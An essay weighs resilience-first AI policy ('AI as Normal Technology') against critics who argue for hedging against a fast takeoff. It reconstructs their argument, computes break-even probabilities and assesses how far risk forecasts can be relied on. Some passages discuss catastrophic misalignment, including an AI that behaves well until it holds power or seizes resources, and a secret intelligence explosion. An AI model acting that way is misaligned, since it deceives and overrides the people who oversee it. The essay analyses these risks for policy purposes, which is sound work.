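# Unequal costs of error: the case against building AI policy on resilience alone

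## Normal technology, fast takeoff and the policy of resilience

Governments have to decide how to treat artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone knows how fast it will improve. One option is a resilience-first policy, which relies mainly on building up in advance a society's capacity to withstand harm, limit it and recover. It rejects nonproliferation, meaning limits on how many actors can obtain powerful AI. These limits include licences for developers, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run them and no one can recall them). The best-known case for such a policy is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

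Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Some critics agree that this is probably right but still object to the policy of resilience. They argue that if AI improved very fast, society would have no time to adapt, and the loss could be far larger than any loss the policy had prevented.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology in a broad sense that includes electricity and the internet, and they accept that AI may transform society as much as either did. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

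Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention yields new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often only after firms and laws have changed. Each stage has its own speed limit. Their main example is factory electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains barely showed in productivity statistics, because owners had to redesign whole factories around the production line to get much benefit from electricity. They argue that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy it, so a sudden jump in what laboratories can build need not mean a sudden jump in its effects on society. They think this holds however fast AI methods improve.

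Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their argument in "AI as Normal Technology" in two ways that matter for policy. First, they describe what they take to be the median outcome, and they have not tried to assign probabilities to it or to the alternatives. A median forecast can be correct and still give a government no information about how bad the unlikely outcomes are. Second, they decline to picture the world beyond the one they describe, because they think people will be better able to prepare for whatever follows once that world has arrived. This assumes that there will be enough time to prepare between the two.

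### The expectation of a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff is a jump, within months or a few years, from AI that can automate AI research to AI far more capable than people. The best-known account of one is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It came out about two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In dkalish's summary of the scenario, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the leading model matches a superhuman programmer working at 30 times human speed by March 2027. AI systems then take over the work of improving AI, and the United States and China race each other. The outcome for humanity depends on whether developers can align the systems, that is, train them to act on human values.

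When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen had median forecasts later than the year in its title. They expected "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply, in 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By November 2025 their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by members of both sides.

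Alexander explains the mechanism in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement in the next two to ten years, in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. This doesn't require a discontinuity, and Alexander argues that continuous progress can still be dangerous, just as the slope of Mount Everest is continuous but nobody should ski down it.

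Slow diffusion does not reassure him because the loop would run inside AI companies. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt a new tool, but AI companies face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use their latest models at once. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. The two sides therefore disagree less about how quickly hospitals adopt AI than about whether an AI company can advance the technology very far on its own.

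### Resilience beside its alternatives

Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguish four approaches to governing emerging technologies. Risk analysis estimates the likelihood and size of a harm, and precaution holds a technology back while its safety remains in doubt. Both apply before harm occurs. Liability applies afterward and makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. Marchant and Stevens also class resilience as an approach that applies after harm.

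They find risk analysis and precaution a poor fit for AI, because the risks are hard to determine before deployment. Liability fits better, although causes can be difficult to establish and the fear of lawsuits may discourage development. Their simplest definition of resilience is "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system can change a great deal under a shock, so long as it protects its core values and functions.

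Narayanan and Kapoor adapt this so that resilience consists of action taken before a harm to limit the damage afterwards. They also distinguish shocks from harms. A shock, such as a sudden rise in what attackers can do, the release of an open-weight model or the theft of a company's model, may or may not hurt anyone. Resilience is meant to make shocks less likely to cause harm, and to make the harm less severe when they do.

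Their example is phishing, fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. So they would put the defence in email filters, browser warnings, operating-system security and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. This meaning of resilience is narrower than the one now current in business, where "AI resilience" covers anything from backup software to corporate governance. More than 50 experts spoke to ITPro for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and could not entirely agree on a definition.

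### Four groups of measures

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups:

- Protection for the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and equitable labour markets.
- Groundwork for later defences and policy: money for research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public AI literacy.
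- Direct preparation that would help on any trajectory: early warning systems, defences against known AI risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, duties to report adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Openness measures: competition between developers, including through open model releases; wide access to AI for defence; and "polycentricity", which means several regulators, ideally in competition, in place of a single one.

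Narayanan and Kapoor call every measure except the openness measures "no regret", because those measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. They acknowledge that the openness measures would build resilience if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They nonetheless recommend that policymakers pursue the openness measures "cautiously" for now, while improving their readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes.

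That recommendation is in tension with a principle from the same essay, that policymakers should prize robustness and prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. By the essay's own account, the openness measures may fail that test. The recommendation therefore depends on the promise to change course, which is worth more for some measures than for others. A government can merge two regulators into one, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

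The essay also does not specify what evidence should prompt a change. Their guide of September 2025 partly fills this gap with a plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents cross capability thresholds for transformative effects in various domains.

### What the policy asks of governments

A resilience-first policy still requires governments to act. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the reading of their view as "Nothing to see here, move along". Narayanan told an interviewer for Persuasion (2026) that policymakers, among others, should treat AI as "a technology to be taken seriously". The two want governments to regulate consequential uses as they appear, and cite the curbs on automated trading that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell reads them as opposing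 only AI safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the frontier AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and not laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan gave the fullest list of duties in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies need help using AI to attack their own systems, so that they find weaknesses before attackers do. Bug bounties, which pay people to report software flaws, should extend beyond technology companies' products. They propose defending against biological weapons with better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. The government would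 have to pass laws, fund the work, coordinate its agencies and quickly warn everyone who needs to know.

Kapoor and Narayanan call US policy responses for resilience so far "underwhelming", and as of May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support. They blame an accumulation of veto points and procedure, and warn that governments that fail to invest now will later be forced into harsher measures. But the same record is a reason not to rely on resilience alone, because a state that rejects nonproliferation and then never invests in resilience ends up with neither.

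### Why defences against one future can worsen the other

Narayanan and Kapoor see a dilemma for policymakers because two different dangers call for opposite policies. If the danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, humanity should unite against it, concentrate power over AI and monitor the few actors who hold it. If the danger is people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare, subverting democracy or exploitation, power should be spread out, which often means making strong AI more widely available. Nonproliferation might therefore contain a superintelligence, but it would also create the concentrated markets and single points of failure that they fear in a world where AI is a normal technology. Open models help in that world but might release an uncontrollable superintelligence.

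They think compromise is unlikely to work. Some measures, such as transparency, help in either future and so need no compromise. Where the two futures require different policies, a halfway policy may serve neither. They also refuse to choose by multiplying probabilities by stakes, because they regard the available probabilities as guesswork.

Alexander accepts that some tradeoffs are inevitable but thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor overstate this one. He writes that hardly anyone in the safety camp wants to ban open models and leave the large companies alone. Actual proposals would mostly restrict those companies or take the form of treaties between states, and he argues that such limits reduce both concentrated power and the danger of misaligned AI. He also doubts that spreading AI widely makes a society quicker to respond. In his example, a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on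 terrorists after an attack would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. This counts only against openness measures, since bug bounties and DNA screening do not spread control over AI. Alexander himself endorses several of the no-regret measures.

### The exchange from 2025 to 2026

The two sides first debated publicly on 6 May 2025, when Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, hosted Lifland and Kapoor. According to dkalish, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slow path was plausible but thought a faster one was much more likely.

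Alexander replied that summer, disputing six theses. One was that policymakers can set aside "speculative" risks, those whose true probability may turn out to be zero. He compared this to early 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic too uncertain to prepare for. He still described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies", and asked policymakers to weigh any tradeoffs that do arise against the possibility that AI will be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced.

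Narayanan and Kapoor published their guide on 9 September 2025. They do not rebut Alexander point by point, because they felt he had mostly talked past them, but they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere they write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. If a policy built on this thesis fails, it will therefore probably fail by a large margin, so critics have good reason to ask what it would take to guard against that failure.

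The magazine *Asterisk* published the joint statement on its blog on 12 November 2025. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft. Both sides agreed, among much else, that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI, if developed within the next decade, would not be a normal technology.

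In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published on 6 May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called the original essay one of the wisest pieces on AI he had read, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He noted that the American economy still fitted the essay, with average growth and unemployment below 5 percent three and a half years after ChatGPT. In their reply later that month, Kapoor and Narayanan report that Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but disagrees with them on risk, and that he thinks AI's emergent dangers justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell.

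Their answer defines an intervention as "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. They also narrow the diffusion argument, pointing out that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Decades of delay in factories and hospitals therefore do not protect against misuse, and the case for resilience against misuse has to rest on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

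Later work listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of essays, includes a June 2026 piece on why AI has not replaced software engineers, Narayanan's July keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML on what work will be left for people, and an August piece arguing from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The August piece bears most directly on fast takeoff, since the loop that Alexander describes cannot close until AI can do that research. But two case studies are thin evidence, and they don't show how long the limits agents had in mid-2026 will last.

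## The argument from unequal costs, premise by premise

The critics of a resilience-first policy compare two mistakes. A government that prepares for a fast takeoff that never comes has spent money and slowed some products, but one that fails to prepare for a takeoff that does come may lose far more, with no chance to correct its mistake. The critics conclude that governments should hedge by taking measures now, despite these drawbacks, to reduce the loss if the unlikely fast takeoff happens.

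In full, the argument has five premises:

1. A fast takeoff has a probability too high to neglect.
2. If a takeoff begins, there will be no time to build defences afterwards.
3. The loss would be vast and permanent.
4. Hedging costs little if AI turns out to be normal, and a government can recover the cost by ending the measure.
5. Policy should weigh the size of possible errors as well as their likelihood.

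Therefore policy should hedge against a fast takeoff.

This wording of the premises is a reconstruction. Most of the material comes from Scott Alexander, who does not number his premises. He argues hardest for premise 5. For premise 1 he relies on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Premises 2 and 3 appear together at the end of his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, where he wants to be ready for a world "where we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". Premise 4 has the least support. Alexander thinks the tradeoffs are smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, but he does not estimate what would be lost under the limits he favours.

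The argument needs both premise 2 and premise 3. If a takeoff did vast damage but came with several years' warning, a government could wait for the warning before spending money. If it came without warning but did only temporary harm, society could rely on resilience to absorb the harm and recover.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander defended premise 5 two years before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, that human extinction through AI is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and that society should therefore "take the plunge". Alexander called the step from "we can't predict anything about this" to "it will be fine" the safe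 uncertainty fallacy.

Alexander looks for a version of Cowen's inference that works, and tests each candidate on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. The first candidate is that the estimate should stay near zero because things rarely kill humanity. But there is no record of approaching starships, and with AI the estimate depends on which record one picks. None of a hundred or so major inventions wiped out humanity, while by his count every one of about a dozen more intelligent successor species wiped out its predecessor. The second candidate is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so 1 percent likely. But anyone can shrink that figure by inventing more outcomes, and nothing makes them equally likely. The third is that an unproven danger should be given a probability of zero, a rule he thinks failed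 badly in the first weeks of COVID-19.

These replies rebut the inference from ignorance to safety, but they don't give a probability for premise 1. Alexander suggests 50 percent for a statement one knows nothing about, but his own point about dividing up outcomes counts against that rule. The rule would give 50 percent to a takeoff by 2030 and 50 percent to a takeoff by 2040, and both can be right only if a takeoff in the 2030s is impossible. He adds that anyone with a different estimate has to make a specific case for it, and that requirement applies to high estimates as much as low ones.

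In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander brings a similar charge against Narayanan and Kapoor. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disastrous harm against its developers' intent, by far the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the question.

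Alexander doubts that the contrast holds. He notes that on the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent and another quarter put it above 40 percent, so that risk has no agreed probability either. He adds that even if the contrast does hold, it is a mistake to treat a risk that might be zero as zero.

Waiting made sense for the asteroid because measurement cost little and resolved the question years before the possible impact. Research on AI would justify the same patience only if it could settle the question before a takeoff began, so how long action on a speculative risk can wait depends on premise 2.

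The charge fits Narayanan and Kapoor only in part. Alexander acknowledges that they do not explicitly recommend neglecting speculative risks, and that he is interpreting them. They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This reason for opposing restrictions does not depend on AI being safe.

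In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that by the time concrete evidence exists it may be too late. They add that governments must still set priorities, and do not worry much about alien invasions. Alexander also argues from aliens, but in his example astronomers have seen a ship, whereas the governments in Narayanan and Kapoor's example have seen no sign of an invasion. Much of the dispute over premise 1 is about which of these situations the present evidence on AI resembles.

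Alexander also argues that a distant danger is worth preparing for. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the gap between their world and whatever follows it to the gap between the first Industrial Revolution and electricity, which he guesses means 50 to 100 years. He replies that people regularly blame earlier generations for leaving problems to grow, and lists the neglect of nuclear power, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities. However, he chose these examples in hindsight, and a list of early preparations that proved useless would seem just as natural. The examples also don't depend on premise 2, since all four problems built up over decades in plain view. Alexander asks here only for "basic common-sense steps", which do not extend to the measures Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

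### The break-even probability

Whether a particular hedge is worth having depends on more than the size of the danger. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff and L the average loss if one occurs. Let C be the cost of the hedge and e the share of L that it removes. Without the hedge, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. The hedge is worth its cost when

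C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C / (eL).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose the hedge costs 1 and a takeoff would cause a loss of 100. If the hedge removes 40 percent of the loss, it is worthwhile when p is above 1/40, or 2.5 percent. If it removes only 5 percent, p must be above 1/5, or 20 percent.

A hedge may also do harm. A licensing rule, for example, could leave a market in the hands of a few companies. Adding the expected harm, H, to the cost changes the condition to p > (C + H) / (eL). With an expected harm of 2, the condition holds for the effective hedge when p is above 7.5 percent, and for the weak one when p is above 60 percent.

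| Cost C | Expected side harm H | Share of loss removed e | Break-even probability (L = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 7.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 60% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the quantities, and the units are arbitrary, but the way the quantities combine carries over to real cases. Because the hedge's effectiveness e is multiplied by the estimated loss L, doubling either one has the same effect. If an opponent shows that a hedge works half as well as its supporters claim, that cancels a doubling of the estimated loss. Side effects can matter even more, since in the example they triple the break-even probability. Yet Alexander writes a lot about how likely and how bad a takeoff would be, and very little about how much of the loss any given restriction would remove.

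L is an average over all fast takeoffs, including those that go well. If half of them ended in a loss of 200 and the other half in no loss, L would be 100.

If the cost of a hedge can be recovered, as in premise 4, the hedge breaks even at a lower probability. Suppose a government that sees AI turn out normal can end the effective hedge and get back half of what the hedge cost. The break-even probability then falls from 2.5 percent to about 1.3 percent.

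A hedge is harder to justify when others are already in place. Once a first hedge has removed 40 of the 100, an equally effective second hedge can remove only 40 percent of the remaining 60, which is 24, and its break-even probability is about 4 percent. Nonproliferation is therefore harder to justify in a country that has already built up its resilience. The exception is when two measures strengthen each other. For example, an early warning system might make a later restriction far more effective by helping a government decide when to impose it.

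The calculation is unnecessary for a no-regret measure, because its benefits in a normal world exceed its cost. It is worth taking even if p is zero. If a measure leaves the loss in a takeoff unchanged or increases it, e is zero or negative, and no value of p justifies the measure as a hedge.

The condition also assumes that someone can assign a number to p. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this, although there are formal rules for choosing without one. The condition still helps locate disagreements, since one person may oppose a measure because they think p is tiny, and another may oppose it because they think e is tiny.

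### Forecasts, wagers and prohibitions

The argument does not predict a fast takeoff. In his 2023 essay Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, wrote that "it may well be fine", and said he would still think Cowen's inference a bad one if AI never did anything wrong. His 33 percent is not an estimate of p, because a takeoff might leave humanity alive. *AI 2027* does treat it as more likely than not that companies will automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a decade. For anyone who agrees, premise 5 adds little, because hedging against the likelier outcome is ordinary prudence. The argument matters most to someone who puts p at perhaps 5 or 10 percent.

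A reader can accept almost everything Narayanan and Kapoor believe and still allow one chance in ten that their causal account of how AI and society affect each other is wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes this account as the core of their thesis and counts anyone who shares it as a subscriber.

But if no normal outcome can refute the argument, years of slow change will not refute it either, just as a house that has not burned down does not show that buying fire insurance was a mistake. Proponents could therefore keep renewing the hedge indefinitely. To avoid this, they need to state their estimates of p and e in advance, along with the evidence that would lower them.

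Some critics of AI safety liken its reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an eternity in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice that belief requires. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds two flaws in the wager. First, many religions promise heaven to their own believers and hell to everyone else, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. Second, people reason badly about infinities and minute probabilities. According to the version of the essay on the blog Thing of Things, people can reason tolerably well about a probability of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000 with practice thinking in numbers, but they mostly confuse themselves at 1 in a billion.

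A break-even probability of 2.5 percent is well inside the manageable range. If e is read as the chance that the hedge averts the whole loss, the chance that the hedge makes the difference is p times e. At break-even that equals C/L, or 1 percent, for both the effective and the weak hedge, and 1 percent is also well inside the manageable range. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, another essay on the same forum, argues that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is less pressing than a risk of 1 in 100 but that nobody can dismiss it out of hand. It suggests that something like 1 in 10 billion would count as Pascalian.

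The argument can still become a wager if L has no limit. If a proponent counts every person who might ever live, L grows without limit, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero, and any hedge is worth taking however large H is. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, remarking that calculations with infinities tend towards absurd conclusions. A proponent can avoid the problem by using a large but finite loss and checking that the hedge is still worth taking. The problem of rival religions also has a counterpart here. A measure that guards against an uncontrollable AI may raise the chance of another disaster, such as a small group using AI to seize lasting power. If that disaster is as bad as the first, H is no longer small.

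The argument from unequal costs compares each measure's downsides with the loss it would prevent, so it also differs from the rule "when in doubt, forbid", which considers only whether a danger is possible. That rule would have forbidden fire, as Cowen implies in his joke about the first people to object to it. Under the argument from unequal costs, the weak hedge with side effects is not justified at any probability below 60 percent, even though it addresses the same danger as the effective hedge. In their reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask people who favour extraordinary measures to specify where they would stop, since demands for unilateral government power will otherwise keep growing as AI improves. Under the break-even condition, they should in principle stop at the first measure whose break-even probability is higher than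 their honest estimate of p. Few proponents have applied this condition to a list of actual measures.

### What the argument targets

Narayanan and Kapoor already accept many hedges. They support their first three groups of resilience measures as no-regret. They went further in the joint statement in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides want alignment research, and ways of controlling AI that would work even if alignment failed. They would not let current AI systems run critical systems, such as data centres and nuclear weapons, on their own. They also want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI makes rapid gains by improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect such an explosion, so they are hedging in case their own forecast is wrong. The conclusion that policy should hedge therefore does not contradict their position.

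Their opposition to restrictions is also a matter of degree. In the reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan call American export controls on chips "a modest intervention" about which reasonable people can differ. They think that voluntary testing of models before release could give defenders time to prepare if companies do it well. They even allow that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. But they reject restrictions on open-weight models, and they reject a regime that would license developers and let governments decide which models may appear. The argument has to show that they are wrong to reject these measures and wrong to support the fourth group, the openness measures.

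Most of their case against nonproliferation concerns e. In the original essay, they point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that training costs keep falling, and that malicious actors can ignore a licence. By May 2026, they estimated that nonproliferation delays the spread of capable models by a few months at most, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require.

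Delaying other actors by a few months would not slow the takeoff that Alexander fears, even if that takeoff itself takes months, because it would begin inside a leading company and the delay would affect only that company's rivals. Nonproliferation would help mainly by keeping the number of developers small enough for governments to monitor, an advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor recognise.

Alexander expects company models to reach a dangerous threshold long before open ones. If he is right, the two main forms of nonproliferation would offer different protection against a fast takeoff: a ban on open-weight models would do little at first, while a licence that set conditions on the leading developers' work could do more. For now, then, the argument from unequal costs is stronger against Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to licensing than against their support for open models. That would change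 as open models approached the threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim, that most nonproliferation measures increase the risks they are supposed to reduce, which would make e negative. They reason that centralised control leads developers to give AI systems more autonomy and more access to private data, so that the systems can make safety decisions themselves. One of their examples is a chatbot that reads a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. If they are right, even someone who thinks a takeoff is 30 percent likely should oppose these measures. But they support this claim with examples of design choices and give no evidence that those choices caused harm. Nor does an export control or a licence require a company to build its systems that way.

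They also make an argument from unequal costs. If nonproliferation is the main defence, they write, one breakthrough that makes models cheaper to train could undermine it, and the damage would be greater in a society that had not invested in resilience. This is a good reason not to rely on nonproliferation alone, but it doesn't settle whether a government that has invested in resilience should add restrictions as well, which is the choice the critics want governments to keep.

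Another objection is that nobody yet knows what to defend against. The Jotwell reviewer reads Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that safety laws against catastrophic harm from advanced AI would be premature now because they would aim at the wrong targets. If so, e would be lower for any detailed rule about how developers must build or test their systems. The objection is weaker against measures that provide more time or information, since these can be useful before anyone knows exactly what the danger is.

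The argument gives less support to the most ambitious proposals from the critics' own side. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the 2026 follow-up to *AI 2027*, sets out what ought to happen. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no runaway would have happened anyway, so the ban would forbid very little. But the two rival powers would still have to inspect each other's AI development for years to verify compliance. C would therefore be large, and premise 4 does not describe such a case.

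## Whether the probability of a fast takeoff can guide policy

A break-even probability helps a government only if the government can judge whether the real probability of a fast takeoff is above or below it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can. They argue this most fully in a 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, about whether estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction should inform policy. A takeoff is a different event from extinction and might end well, so some of their objections are weaker when applied to takeoff estimates, but most still apply because neither event has happened.

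### Three ways to back up a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by induction, by deduction or by appeal to personal judgement.

Induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The choice of data might shift the estimate by 20 percent, which the insurer can tolerate. For extinction through AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

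Deducing a probability requires a trustworthy model. Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroids hit Earth, though nobody has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency changes with size. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as many computations as a human brain, and then guess how many that is. Even a correct guess would not show whether people could control the system.

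That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The highest estimate in the experts' middle half was at least 100 times the lowest in the superforecasters' middle half.

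Someone who always overestimates tiny risks could keep an excellent forecasting record for life, so trusting the forecaster with the best record doesn't ensure accurate estimates of those risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. With the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of ranking the first above the second. With the Brier score, another common measure of accuracy, it would take about a trillion.

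This difficulty shrinks quickly as the probabilities grow. Under the logarithmic rule, the number of forecasts needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the floor, so a forecaster who never went below 10 percent could be detected after about ten thousand forecasts, still more than most people will ever make. But the objection is strongest for risks of one in a million, whereas the hedges in dispute have break-even probabilities of a few percent or more.

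Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters' estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to guess high. Nobody can test this for extinction. For AI capabilities, recent errors have been underestimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed. A reader of the survey pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference was only a few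 solutions. Still, the institute had earlier found similar underestimates on three other benchmarks.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build up a record on them. In 2024 more than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little, since the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They added that if they believed the forecast for parity in the full sense of the words, they would want the safe transition to human-level AI to be a global priority. So they let forecasts guide policy when the question is a good one. A fast takeoff is more like these milestones than like extinction, because it is a change in the technology and some of the steps towards it are measurable.

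People with different politics doubt estimates of AI risk, and some of the replies come from outside the AI safety camp. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that extrapolating from deaths caused by present AI would give a very low risk, but for the wrong technology. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replies that stating beliefs as probabilities lets the public see who predicts AI progress well, and that such forecasts complement scenarios and qualitative predictions. That is a good reason to collect forecasts, but it doesn't make any particular figure reliable enough to justify a ban.

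### Asteroids, nuclear war and risks that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the asteroid YR4 with nuclear war because the two involve different kinds of uncertainty. The asteroid was already either on course to hit Earth or not, and astronomers lacked only the measurements to tell which. Whether a nuclear war breaks out depends on events that have not yet happened. They call a risk speculative if its uncertainty is of the first kind and research might show that the true risk is zero.

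In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this class because the case for it rests on assumptions that may be false. The classic example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. They argue that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at simpler tasks long before anyone gave it power. If told to get paperclips quickly, it might steal them, and its owners would shut it down. An AI might instead behave well until it had power, which they treat as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help.

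In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Alexander denies that forecasting nuclear war is different in kind from forecasting AI catastrophe. Besides the Metaculus forecasts, he cites two groups of skilled forecasters who disagreed tenfold about a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. He argues that someone with perfect foreknowledge would give each event a probability of either 0 or 100 percent. Human forecasters can start from one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but nobody would keep using that rate if a president announced that he was launching his missiles. Alexander concedes that AI catastrophe is harder to forecast, but calls this a difference of degree.

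He is right that nuclear forecasts are less well grounded than the contrast suggests. But Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research could reveal it to be zero, and wide disagreement among forecasters does not refute that definition. A more serious problem is that they call misalignment speculative because research could resolve the uncertainty, but later in the same essay predict that the two camps' differences are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". If that prediction is right, the asteroid is a poor comparison for misalignment, because no measurement will settle the question.

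The distinction also matters less to a decision made today than it might seem to. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that the assumptions behind misalignment are false, in which case the risk is zero, and thinks the risk would be 30 percent if they are true. This person should act on a probability of 3 percent, just as they would for a war that was 3 percent likely. The distinction does affect the value of research, which could move the probability of an asteroid strike to 0 or 100 percent but could change the probability of a war only a little.

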